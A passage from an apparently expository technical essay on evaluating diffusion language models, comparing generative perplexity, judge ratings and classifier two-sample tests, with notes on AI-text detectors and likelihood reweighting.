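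Amin and colleagues tested this student against MDLM on 40 documents per setting. The student's generative perplexity was 1.5 to 4.7 times better, but the judge rated MDLM higher for quality in seven of eight comparisons, with a tie in the eighth, and higher for variety in all eight. At 16 steps with sharper sampling, MDLM scored 6.6 for variety and the student 2.0. The student often repeated fluent passages. Training against a classifier also tended to reduce variety in language GANs. The samples are small, and the result provides little evidence about classifiers as a measure, because the classifier used in training compared the student with its teacher, not with real text.

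Fixed detectors do poorly on these models too. *Can You Detect the Difference?* (2025) reports that detectors built for left-to-right models missed LLaDA's text much more often, because it was about as predictable as human writing.

A classifier test would detect several of the faults that generative perplexity misses. It would identify the periodic generator after a single example and could reach 75% accuracy against the generator that never writes about sport. It would also detect the improvement in the two-bit example, where prediction loss rises. Its accuracy, unlike a MAUVE score, would mean the same in any setup.

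A classifier two-sample test would probably not rank these models well at the usual length of 1,024 tokens, because a strong classifier could score close to 100% against all of them, as it would against the blurred model. An evaluator could lower the accuracies by cutting the documents into shorter passages, but would then miss long-range repetition. Rare omissions like the gapped model's would also barely affect the test's result.

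In principle, a classifier could recover the missing likelihood by the same reweighting that Deng and colleagues used. An evaluator would train it to separate the diffusion model's text from that of a left-to-right model R, then multiply R(x) by the classifier's odds to get G(x) for any held-out document. Over 1,024 tokens, however, the true odds can be extremely large or small, and a trained classifier estimates such values badly. Its errors would also be largest on the held-out documents, because they are real text and the classifier would have trained only on generated text.
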